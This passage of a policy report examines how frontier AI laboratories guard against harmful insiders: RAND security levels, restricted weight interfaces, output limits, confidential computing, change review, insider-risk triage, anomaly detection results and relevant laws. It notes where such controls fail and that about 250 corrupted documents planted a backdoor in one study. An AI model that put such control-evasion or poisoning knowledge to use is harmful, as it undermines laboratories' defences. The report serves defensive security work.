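The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to normal work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. A strict limit would barely affect a server that stores old models, but could severely disrupt one that handles requests from the public.

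Limits on how much data a server can send out also don't stop an employee from misusing a model. One of RAND's examples is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. That is far too slow for copying a frontier model, but it allows more than 100 pages of plain text an hour, and an extremist might need only a few.

### Using a model without touching its weights

Most people who work with a model do not need to read its weights. They need to send it text, measure its answers or train it further, and software can do these things for them without giving them the files. At SL3, RAND requires even authorised staff to use an interface that makes copying the weights difficult, and RAND offers three designs for this interface.

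In the first, staff can use only functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, they can send text to the model and receive text back. For training, trusted researchers can send data through the model and return corrections, but the software blocks access to the weights themselves. Reviewers have to consider repeated use, because a function that reveals a tiny part of the model each time could eventually reveal all of it.

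The second design lets researchers run any code they like inside a secure environment but limits how much data can leave it. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might receive 1 gigabyte of output a month, with no more than 50 accounts. At that rate, one person with one account would need more than 40 years to take a four-bit copy of the 2-terabyte model, but 50 people, or one person who controlled 50 accounts, could do it in ten months. The design therefore also needs a limit on total output that is much lower than the 50 allowances combined, such as RAND's 1 per cent a year.

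The third design is an isolated room where engineers can do anything with the weights, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring storage devices in or out. It suits unusual research that the other two designs cannot support, but it is expensive, hard to expand, and depends on finding every device that a person might carry.

RAND notes that many existing research tools meet none of these conditions because they give the user full access to the weights. These tools include popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. To meet the conditions, a laboratory has to rebuild tools that some of its safety researchers use every day.

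An interface controls what researchers can do, but an administrator of the underlying computers, who may work for a cloud provider, may have enough control to read the computers' memory. Confidential computing addresses this by processing data in an isolated part of the hardware that even the administrator cannot inspect.

In RAND's version, the sealed area generates an encryption key and never releases it. The weights stay encrypted everywhere outside that area. The hardware runs only code that the laboratory has audited and digitally signed, and that code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only the answer. If an administrator replaced the code with a version that sent out the weights, the hardware would not run it.

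RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a promising next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips, and the available versions did not protect against physical attacks on the chip. Even a perfect version would run flawed code if an insider got it past the people who approve code for signing, so the laboratory would still need the two-person rule for that approval.

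### Reviewing changes to data, code and instructions

To stop an employee from tampering with a model, a laboratory has to control what goes into it. It can require a second person to review each change before it takes effect, and keep a record of who made it, who approved it and when. At SL2, RAND asks laboratories to record all sensitive actions in logs that people can add to but not edit. At SL4, hardware has to prevent editing, for instance by sending the logs through a one-way connection to a separate network. Without such protection, an employee with enough authority could make a change and then erase the evidence.

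A chatbot's instructions are the easiest to review because they are short enough for a colleague to read in full. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review process and changed Grok's instructions. A better system would have made the change technically impossible without a second person's approval. Many companies will want a way to skip that approval when a product needs an urgent fix at night. They can make this safer by alerting several people at once and automatically restoring the old instructions unless someone else approves the new ones within a few hours.

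Code is harder to review. A deliberate flaw may look like an honest mistake, and a reviewer with 500 lines to check may miss both. Review still forces a saboteur to write something that can pass as a mistake. RAND also wants laboratories to keep a secure master copy of software that protects the weights and frequently compare it with the copies in use. Comparing hashes, short digital fingerprints that differ after even a tiny change, makes this quick. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add reproducible builds, which let a second person turn the same source code into a finished program and confirm that the result is identical. This would expose someone who showed reviewers clean code but installed something else.

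Training data is the hardest asset to protect from an employee acting alone. Nobody can read billions of documents, and Souly and colleagues found that 250 corrupted ones were enough to plant a simple backdoor in their experiments. A laboratory can still record the source of each batch, require a second person to approve it, and save a cryptographic hash at approval for the training system to check before use. These steps would catch an employee who altered the data between review and training, but not one who submitted corrupted examples that looked normal, so the laboratory would also have to test the finished model.

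Fine-tuning data deserves closer inspection than text from the public internet. There is far less of it, so people can examine a useful sample.

### Keeping safeguards on for staff

A laboratory can apply the same filters to its staff as to the public. Accountants and most engineers don't need an internal model's unfiltered knowledge of viruses to do their work. At SL3, RAND recommends that sufficiently capable models have no separate interface that bypasses the usual monitoring and constraints. It also recommends blocking queries about dangerous content and suspending accounts after severe attempts to obtain it.

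Safety testers still need a model without safeguards, but the other controls can limit their access. For example, a tester could have access for two weeks, for one biology project, with the filters for hacking and chemistry still on. The laboratory could require a second tester to join the most sensitive sessions. It could also keep the model on computers that prevent copying text, although testers could still remember answers or write them down.

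Requiring a second tester would be impractical for ordinary use, since employees and their AI agents may send a model thousands of requests a day. Automatic filters therefore have to screen requests from most staff. Filters miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones, and a researcher whose harmless questions about proteins are repeatedly blocked will ask for an exemption. If managers grant exemptions freely, the laboratory will gradually return to unfiltered access for everyone.

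RAND designed its security levels to prevent theft, and the specialised hardware it proposes for SL5 would not stop an employee from misusing a model. A laboratory could protect its weights from the most capable intelligence services and still let an employee ask an internal model how to attack a hospital's computers. The levels are therefore a poor measure of how well a laboratory protects itself against misuse by its own employees.

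### What RAND asks for at each level

Each of RAND's security levels includes everything required by the levels below it.

| Level | Checks on people | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Background checks for all staff, and extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or sensitive systems | Restricted interfaces, expiring permissions, caps of 100, 50 and 20 people, two approvals for sensitive code, and no access for third-party services |
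| SL4 | A reliability programme like the US military's for nuclear weapons staff, for those with direct access; a government-style insider-threat programme for everyone with internal access; occasional integrity tests | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing when available, a 24-hour wait for changes to the interface, and no physical entry by one or two people without further approval |
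| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for the most restricted US secrets, and security for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material | A completely isolated network outside public use, no one working alone, and approval by several people before any information leaves |

The SL4 rule on physical entry prevents two infiltrators working together from reaching the machines by themselves. At SL5, RAND also limits the total data leaving the isolated network to 50 gigabytes a month, however many people approve the transfers.

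RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it would still protect the weights after all the others failed. An approval rule and an output limit therefore count as one layer if the same administrator can switch off both.

RAND stated in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people trying to make SL5 possible for American laboratories. If the estimate was right, most laboratories in May 2025 had not yet fully reached SL3, the first level meant to stop their own employees. The estimate was informal, however, and companies have tightened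 their security since.

### Protecting research ideas

Limits on file and network access do much less to protect research ideas, which people carry in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the 20 experts at a workshop worried most about leaks through people, including employees who reveal something in casual conversation or at a conference. Their report therefore focuses on limiting how much each person learns, with a separate set of levels for what they call algorithmic insights.

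At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, with little formal procedure. At the third, the laboratory defines its compartments, lists who may access each, labels documents and monitors information that moves between compartments. It also bans personal devices and removable storage for AI research. At the fourth, the laboratory encrypts each compartment separately, and access to the most sensitive ideas requires two people or a team. Staff must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and work remotely only from approved places.

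The fourth level also includes compulsory holidays and job rotation. Banks have long used both against fraud, because some schemes fail when the person running them is away. At a laboratory, a replacement might notice unexplained changes that a colleague had been making to a dataset. Even a company that did not want the rest of the fourth level could use these measures as a cheap way to look for tampering.

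At the fifth level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff would need a government clearance or an equivalent check, could not do this work remotely, and might live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that the ban on working across compartments is particularly hard for AI research, because improving a model often means combining ideas from several fields.

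Few laboratories would need the strictest measures to stop extremists, since those measures are meant for states that could use a stolen method to train a rival model. Compartments have wider value, because an employee confined to one project is also less able to tamper with other projects or find an unfiltered model being tested elsewhere in the company.

### The cost to research speed

Laboratories compete to release better models, and every approval takes time. Some OpenAI employees who warned about security concluded that their leaders cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". AsiaOne also quotes OpenAI's reply that it invests heavily in protecting against insiders as well as criminals and states.

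How much a control slows work depends mainly on how many people it affects and how often. If 1,000 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day to access requests, the laboratory loses 250 hours of work a day, equal to about 31 full-time researchers, or 3 per cent of the group. But most researchers will never encounter a 24-hour delay if it applies only to the code that guards the weights. Slow approvals for everyday work are also a security problem, because people who have to wait will share accounts or ask for permanent access.

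Good interfaces can reduce the conflict. RAND notes that a laboratory can let many people work with a model while very few can copy it. Building the interfaces takes skilled engineers away from other projects, as OpenAI's reassignment of a quarter of its production engineers suggests, but most of this work only has to be done once. It is likely to take more work when a company has to rebuild systems that thousands of people already use.

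Compartmentalisation wastes research time in ways that better software cannot prevent. A researcher who cannot see another team's failed experiment may spend a month repeating it, and nobody will know the month was wasted. Thiergart argues that the extreme separation common in American government programmes would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote site.

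Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts mostly agreed on these costs but disagreed about whether the benefits justified them. They consider the first two levels inexpensive and the third similar to what defence contractors already do. The fourth and fifth would change how a laboratory operates.

Secrecy between teams also makes it harder for employees to notice that something is wrong. Someone reviewing a colleague's change to a training dataset needs to know enough about the project to recognise a strange request. If a laboratory divides its work too finely, its approvers may not know enough to tell when they should refuse.

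## How would a laboratory notice a harmful insider after hiring?

If an approver refuses a strange request but nobody asks why the colleague made it, the refusal achieves little. Following up is the job of an insider-risk programme, which is the staff, rules and tools an organisation uses to prevent, notice and handle harm by insiders.

### From first sign to decision

Reports from colleagues and alerts from security software should reach the same small team, so that the team can consider them together. For example, an engineer might tell a colleague that the company's executives deserve to die, and in the same week security software might report that the engineer's account has opened files from a project the engineer does not work on. The remark may be a bad joke, and the files may have turned up in an ordinary search, but together they deserve a closer look.

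The team first sorts concerns by urgency. If the engineer has named a victim or a date, the team should call the police at once and meet afterwards. Otherwise, it looks for an ordinary explanation. A manager may confirm that the engineer has just joined the project, or others at the table may remember the remark differently. Most concerns should end at this stage, within a day or two.

If no ordinary explanation turns up, security, legal and personnel staff review the case together. Security staff can read the logs, and personnel staff may know that the engineer is in a dispute with a manager or about to lose their job. Lawyers can advise on what the company may examine and how to preserve evidence for a court. The laboratory also needs a researcher on the review who can judge whether the files were useful for the engineer's work. The engineer's manager should give information but not decide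 the outcome, since the manager may be a friend or the cause of the engineer's grievance.

During the review, the laboratory can suspend the engineer's access to model weights and unfiltered models while leaving their pay and other work alone. The restrictions have to match the danger the engineer poses. Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, gave WikiLeaks a huge collection of classified files in 2010. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, note that the Army took away Manning's weapon but not her access to information after she had a violent episode and was demoted, when her discharge was already planned.

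The laboratory should report a credible threat or evidence of a crime to the police and give them the preserved logs. A grievance without a threat may call for a new manager or some help. If the concern was unfounded, the laboratory should restore the engineer's access on a definite date and tell the few people who knew about the review that it is over. The colleague who reported the remark should at least learn that somebody looked into it, because people who hear nothing may not report the next one.

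### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers published the best-known account of how an employee becomes dangerous in a CIA journal in 2015. Their critical-path model has four parts, which tend to accumulate in roughly this order:

- *Predispositions* are what a person brings to the job, such as a psychiatric disorder that affects judgment, a history of breaking rules, or ties to a hostile group.
- *Stressors* are events that put such a person under pressure, such as a bereavement, a debt or a bad performance review.
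- *Concerning behaviours* are what colleagues can see, from arguments and absences to breaches of security rules.
- *Problematic organisational responses* are the employer's mistakes, which include ignoring the behaviour and reacting so harshly that the person becomes angrier.

Few employees have all four, and good management or a change of circumstances can take someone off the path. A review team can use the model to ask specific questions instead of guessing at a person's character. In the engineer's case, the team would ask what had changed recently, who else had noticed, and whether its own next step might make matters worse.

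In one study of past offenders that Shaw and Sellers cite, 80 per cent had already come to their organisation's attention for concerning behaviour. In another, of insider attacks in the financial sector, someone else had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31 per cent of cases. Co-workers were among those who knew in 64 per cent of those cases, or about a fifth of all the attacks.

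These figures, like the sabotage figures that Bunn and Sagan cite, cover only known offenders and are a poor basis for prediction. Shaw and Sellers also write that normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. This claim is hard to test because an investigator who already knows about the betrayal will easily find something maladjusted in the person's past. Shaw and Sellers are modest about prediction, however, calling the science of determining security risks a field in its infancy and recommending separate, specialised assessments for violence.

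Shaw has since helped to turn the model into scoring tools. One takes an analyst about two hours per case, and a shorter index produces a similar score within 20 minutes. The shorter index could help a triage team decide which cases need a full review, but its score is built from the histories of known offenders and is a poor reason to punish anyone. Shaw has also added stressors, including redundancies, changes of leadership and conflicts between an employee's values and the organisation's. Conflicts over values are so common at AI laboratories that they are very weak evidence about any individual.

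### A spy with an excellent record

The model depends on something visibly going wrong, but an infiltrator may arrive already committed to a cause, need no grievance to act, and do good work for years. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), is a well-documented case against which to test the model. She acted from conviction and was committed before she joined, although she was neither violent nor an extremist.

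According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency the next year and worked there as an analyst for 16 years, during which she received a national award for intelligence work. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, and a court sentenced her to 25 years in prison.

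Shaw and Sellers do find signs of the critical path in her life. Her father campaigned for Puerto Rican independence, she had studied in Madrid, she alienated some colleagues, and she once left an urgent meeting at the Pentagon during a crisis. But many loyal officials fit that description. Security officers knew about her views on foreign policy and worried about her access, according to Intel Today's *Spy Quotes* (2020), but they had no reason to think she was passing on secrets, and she had passed a polygraph. Before 1996, a programme that relied on a decline in her work or conduct would have had almost nothing to act on.

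That year a colleague told Scott Carmichael, a security official, that Montes might be under Cuban influence, based on little more than a gut feeling. Carmichael questioned her. CNN (2016) reports that he sensed she was hiding something but had to drop the matter. Four years later he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent who had visited the Guantanamo Bay naval base at a particular time. He checked that detail against a list of DIA employees and remembered the interview.

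The critical-path model therefore gives poor early warning of a committed infiltrator, though Montes's case did depend on a colleague's report. The report proved nothing by itself, but it became useful because Carmichael had kept a record and another agency later supplied a fact he could check. If a laboratory deletes every unresolved concern after a month, it can't compare those concerns with evidence that arrives later, but keeping every rumour forever would leave it with a file of gossip about innocent people. A reasonable compromise is to keep unresolved concerns for a fixed number of years, let very few people open them, and require a new fact before anyone reopens a case.

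Twelve security experts, each with at least 20 years' experience, reached a similar view about infiltrators in 2009, when Catrantzos put three rounds of questions to them for *Tackling the Insider Threat*. At first they thought a disgruntled employee was the worst threat and recommended familiar remedies such as audits, vetting and electronic monitoring. After considering the problem from an attacker's side, they decided that an infiltrator was more dangerous, and that an organisation should rely more on its working teams and less exclusively on security specialists. This is the opinion of only 12 people, and it concerns attacks that could destroy an institution, so it does not contradict the British finding that infiltrators are rare.

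### How anomaly detection works

Anomaly detection software learns what each account normally does and raises an alert when the account does something unusual. It might learn that an engineer logs in from one city, works with four code repositories and copies a few megabytes a day. It can then flag the engineer for opening a new repository or copying much more data than usual. Some systems also compare people with colleagues who do the same job.

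Unusual events happen all the time, so a good system combines several weak signals before it bothers anyone. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, gives each signal a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and updates a person's risk score *r* with this rule:

new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

One signal with a weight of 0.5 raises a score of zero to 0.5, and a second signal of the same weight raises it to 0.75. Signals that occur often count for less. In the version Canale recommends, an alert rule that fires 90 times a day has a tenth of the weight of one that almost never fires.

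Researchers usually test such systems on CERT, a dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes the popular version, r4.2, as 17 months of synthetic records from a virtual organisation with 1,000 staff, 70 of them malicious. The records include logins, file use, emails and web visits.

Two studies tried to find planted insiders without giving analysts too many false alarms. Canale compared a system that alerted on every departure from a person's normal behaviour with one that combined signals. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed rules with a system that required several pieces of evidence before confirming an alert. It used a subset of 252 simulated employees over 501 days.

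| System | Share detected | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Canale: any departure from normal behaviour | 89% | 291 |
| Canale: combined signals | 46–47% | 1.5–5.4 |
| Kausar and colleagues: fixed rules | 100% | 79.7 |
| Kausar and colleagues: several pieces of evidence | 81% | 6.3 |

The two pairs of results are not directly comparable, because the researchers counted detections and false alarms differently. Within each pair, fewer false alarms came with fewer detected attacks. If an analyst needed half an hour per alert, 291 false alarms would occupy about 18 people full time, while 5.4 would take one person less than three hours. The Canale system that raised fewer false alarms missed more than half of the attacks.

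### Why simulated employees may mislead

The best system tested by Kausar and colleagues wrongly flagged 23 per cent of innocent employees, so their results are weaker than they look. The data covered 252 simulated employees, 70 of them insiders. Of the people the system flagged, 58 per cent were insiders, which works out at 57 correct flags and 42 wrong ones among the 182 innocent employees. At the same rate, a laboratory with 5,000 staff and one extremist would flag about 1,150 innocent people in 501 days.

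Rates for single actions can mislead even more. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), the full r4.2 dataset contains almost 33 million actions, of which 7,316 are abnormal. A detector that flagged 1 per cent of the normal actions would produce nearly 328,000 false alarms. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) criticises earlier work on CERT for relying on measures that do not account for the burden of false alarms on analysts.

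Kausar and colleagues also wrongly describe CERT, which is simulated, as a real enterprise dataset. Specialists inserted the abnormal actions by hand, so a detector that finds them has partly learned what those specialists thought misconduct looked like. An actual extremist may do something they didn't imagine. The simulated innocent staff are probably more predictable than researchers who start a new experiment every week. The dataset also describes office work in 2010 and 2011, before staff could ask an internal AI model for help with a weapon.

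Canale's test on real records went much worse. It used 58 days of login data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, including a security exercise in which testers played the attackers. Signals for new behaviour fired 32,000 times a day, mostly because staff were logging in to machines they had not used before. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, Canale's systems found the testers' activity only once. The comparison is a little unfair, because these systems work by linking several kinds of record and here they had only one. An AI laboratory that links its login, file, building and model-use records should do better, but nobody has published a result from a frontier laboratory showing how much better.

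Language models can read alerts faster than people can, but they dismiss some real attacks. In Canale's simulations, a model removed 90 per cent of the false alarms it saw but also discarded 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks. Results also depend heavily on the model. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two models that are now old. Both caught all four planted threats, but one raised false alarms on about 10 per cent of harmless cases and the other on 45 per cent.

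Canale got better results by fixing in advance which alerts the model could close. With Gemini 4 in that limited role, the whole system caught 61 per cent of simulated attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. It caught 17 per cent of attacks of kinds that Canale had not used to tune the rules. A laboratory should expect its software to be much better at catching attacks like those it has already seen than at catching new kinds.

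### Reviewing what staff ask internal models

Records of what employees ask internal models give laboratories evidence that most other employers do not have. An extremist who wants a model's help with an attack has to describe at least part of the problem to it. Delaney and colleagues want laboratories to tell regulators whether they log all such conversations, whether they look for unusual patterns in them, and how they review employees who cause concern. They also want laboratories to report how many people were flagged, as far as employment and privacy law allows.

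For most staff, an automatic filter can flag requests about weapons or dangerous pathogens for a reviewer. Many of these requests will have innocent explanations, such as a news story the employee had just read. Some may come from an AI agent working under the employee's account, so the log should record which requests agents sent.

The same filter would flag safety testers' requests all day, because their job is to ask about weapons. A better method is to compare their requests with an approved test plan that lists who is testing what, with which model and until when. Much safety testing uses fixed sets of questions, which software can recognise and set aside. If a team sent 10,000 requests a day and 98 per cent came from such a set, a specialist could sample the remaining 200.

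The specialist needs enough biology or chemistry to recognise a question that does not belong in the test, and should come from outside the testers' team. They will also read dangerous answers. A searchable archive of everything an unfiltered model has explained about weapons would be very useful to an extremist, so the laboratory has to protect the archive as carefully as the model and record who opens it.

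Some threats require faster review than others. Someone planning a biological attack would still need materials and laboratory work after getting an answer from the model, so a review within a few days could come in time. An attack on a computer network might follow within the hour. For hacking requests, the AI laboratory therefore depends more on filters that block the answer than on people who read it later.

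Delaney and colleagues also recommend security tests that simulate an insider threat. With the security chief's approval, a laboratory could ask a trusted employee to submit some suspicious but harmless requests, then count how many the reviewers noticed. Without such tests, a month with no reports could mean either that nothing suspicious happened or that reviewers missed it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have made public

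OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly hired people from government security agencies. Anthropic hired people from American intelligence agencies to look for risks among its own employees, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic told the newspaper that it monitors insider risk and has strict vetting and access controls. The company's share-offering filing warns that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join.

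OpenAI has hired from the CIA. In August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

These appointments show that both companies take spying seriously, but they are little guide to how well either would notice an extremist. The report presents the measures as defences against foreign states, and former intelligence officers may be more practised at spotting a recruited agent than at spotting a colleague drifting towards violence. The published accounts omit the size of the teams, the records they read, the number of employees they have investigated and what happened to those employees.

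### Does surveillance silence colleagues?

Close monitoring may drive away the people a laboratory most wants to keep. It may also make those who stay less willing to report a concern, because they do not want to hand a friend over to a department they fear. Catrantzos warns that adding more and more controls can alienate both employees and security staff. Shaw and Sellers mention reasons colleagues already have to stay silent: worry about damaging someone's career, fear of retaliation, and the belief that management favours that person. One of the experts Catrantzos consulted thought that co-workers were more likely to defend a well-liked traitor than to report one.

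The evidence for this objection is mostly professional opinion, and nobody seems to have measured how many researchers leave a laboratory because of monitoring. But the objection matters because colleagues are a valuable source of information, and a laboratory with better software could easily end up less safe if its employees were no longer willing to talk. Colleagues knew something specific in about a fifth of the financial-sector attacks, a colleague's hunch began the Montes inquiry, and OpenAI's own staff found the recorder hidden in its conference room.

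Laboratories still need logs. Co-workers apparently knew nothing specific in the other four-fifths of those attacks, and an engineer who works from home may have no close colleagues. Co-workers also can't see a person's private conversations with an internal model.

Recording every use of an unfiltered model, or every attempt to copy weights, affects a small number of sensitive actions, and most researchers will understand the reason for it. Reading everybody's messages for signs of unhappiness is more intrusive. Shaw describes software that does this by looking for unusual levels of anger, blame and victimisation. At an AI laboratory, it could flag many safety researchers and push their arguments into private channels, where managers would not hear their criticism or warnings.

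Monitoring emails may not add much. When Kausar and colleagues removed email evidence, such as outside recipients and attachments, from their system, it still found 81 per cent of the insiders, with almost the same number of false alarms. The emails were simulated, so this is weak evidence about real ones, but it does not support starting with email monitoring, the most intrusive measure.

*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes building trust as one of the purposes of personnel security. To build trust, a laboratory can tell staff what it records and who may read it, and require a second person to approve any search of an individual's messages. It can also tell staff how many reports ended with no action. Delaney and colleagues recommend confidential channels for employees who think an outsider is targeting them. Someone facing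 blackmail will use such a channel only if they expect help rather than immediate dismissal.

### When someone leaves

Departures need care because dismissal can trigger an attack. Shaw and Sellers cite research in which employees who had already been dismissed carried out more than 80 per cent of the sabotage of critical-infrastructure computer systems. Most dismissed people never commit sabotage, and they would probably account for a smaller share of attacks by extremists, who may have no quarrel with the employer. But ending access on time takes little effort and protects against both aggrieved and extremist leavers.

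When a laboratory dismisses someone, it should close their accounts during the meeting where they are told. A list of the person's equipment and access, prepared beforehand, helps because a researcher may have a badge, several laptops, cloud accounts, passwords shared with a team, and AI agents that keep running under their name. Changing the shared passwords is easy to forget. If the person worked for a contractor, the laboratory depends on the contractor to report the departure, so the contract should require a report the same day.

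How a company treats departing employees can also affect whether they retaliate. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' communications and hacked the company several years later. He said his motive was humiliation at the rude and angry way security staff had treated him when he left. His account is self-serving, but a company can treat departing employees courteously without weakening security, by giving them a private meeting, prompt final pay and the name of someone to call about practical problems.

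It is harder to decide when to remove access if an employee resigns. Locking people out as soon as they give notice protects the laboratory's files, but other employees will learn to hide their plans until their last day. A fairer rule is to end everyone's access to weights and unfiltered models on the day they give notice, and leave their ordinary accounts open until they have handed over their work. The security team can then review their recent downloads and model use. The laboratory should also hold an exit interview, because people who no longer depend on a manager's goodwill may mention a colleague who frightened them.

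## What do laws and company commitments require, and what do they forbid?

No US or EU law fully specifies how an AI laboratory must protect itself against its own employees. The EU comes closest, with a voluntary code that includes background checks on people who could access unreleased model weights. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a security plan, but lets them decide most of its contents. Older, more specific employment and privacy laws limit how far a company may go in looking for extremists among its staff.

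### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model in the EU, wherever the company is based. For the most capable models, the company must assess and reduce serious risks and provide adequate cybersecurity. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives the practical details. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, and Meta refused. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that do not sign may show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

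A signatory must state which attackers its security should withstand, and these must include insiders. The listed measures include training staff to recognise and report insider threats, and running background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. A signatory may use different measures if it can justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

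The Code's glossary, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies among possible insider threats, and an extremist employee would clearly fit the category. The glossary describes an outside, non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, but it has no such benchmark for insiders. One company could therefore plan for a careless junior engineer and another for a determined administrator with an accomplice, and both could say they had covered the insider threat.

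The company must give the AI Office a report on each model, including every security measure, by the time the model goes on the market. It cannot redact the report unless national security law requires it to. It generally has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The public sees at most a summary. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

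The Act's timing suits public risks better than insider risks. Employees may use a model for weeks or months before it goes on sale, and Delaney and colleagues note that the Act does not specify whether it covers purely internal use. The AI Office may therefore know least about a model when an extremist employee would have the greatest advantage over the public.

Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved, or within two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because these deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident, they would not speed up the discovery of a theft like Linwei Ding's, which Google took about 19 months to detect.

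### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company.

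The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially the same text. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. A laboratory could therefore be penalized for falling short of a demanding plan but not for following a weak one, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise little. In California only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

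California also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or one day if people could soon be killed or badly hurt, as Delaney and colleagues note. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the company might have to tell the EU within five days without having to tell California.

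| Rule | What it requires on insiders | Is it binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity, without specific insider measures | Yes | The AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | A security goal that includes insiders, with background checks or a justified alternative | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act | The AI Office |
| SB 53 | A published plan to protect unreleased weights from internal and external parties | Yes, but the company writes the plan | California's attorney general |
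| RAISE Act | Nearly the same as SB 53 | From January 2027 | New York State |
| US rules for classified contracts | An insider-threat programme | Only for companies cleared for classified work | The Defense Department, for most contractors |

### What Washington asks

The US government has mostly asked laboratories to cooperate. In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told federal agencies to help leading developers protect their work against insider threats and other dangers. The plan created no duty for companies.

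An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers laboratory staff. Early access also creates more insiders, since officials who test an unreleased model could misuse it.

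The clearest binding federal rule on insiders predates the laws and commitments on AI. It requires a company cleared for classified government work to run an insider-threat programme under a named senior official, train its cleared staff and report worrying information about them. Because the rule exists to protect classified information, it would not necessarily cover a commercial model's weights or the researchers without clearances who train the model.

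### What the companies promise

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and most risk-management initiatives remained voluntary. Under SB 53, a large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own published framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been the most explicit about which insiders it excludes. In the 2024 version, the ASL-3 standard was meant to protect model weights from attackers including terrorist organisations and the company's own employees. Version 2.2, from May 2025, excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as people with persistent access to systems that process the weights or the ability to request more access. Anthropic made this change about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

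The exclusion meant that the standard did not cover the employees best placed to copy a model. It still covered a terrorist group attacking from outside, but not a terrorist who worked on the training systems. Anthropic openly acknowledged this gap, and did so again in its February 2026 risk report. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect that month. In the roadmap published with it, Anthropic set a goal of keeping central records of important development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and models.

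OpenAI makes a broader promise in its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, suggested limiting access to a short list of named people once a model became sufficiently dangerous. The second, from April 2025, calls for safeguards that withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)", as quoted by Delaney and colleagues. The second version does not grade insiders by their access or skill, so it covers all of them, but an auditor would struggle to decide whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

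Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had its own scale of security levels in May 2024, but since version 2, in February 2025, it has stated its recommendations using RAND's security levels (SLs). Version 3, from September 2025, recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It reserves SL3 and SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, so Google DeepMind's recommendation for the models most useful in a mass-casualty attack does not include stopping an employee. The company's actual security may well be stronger than the framework recommends.

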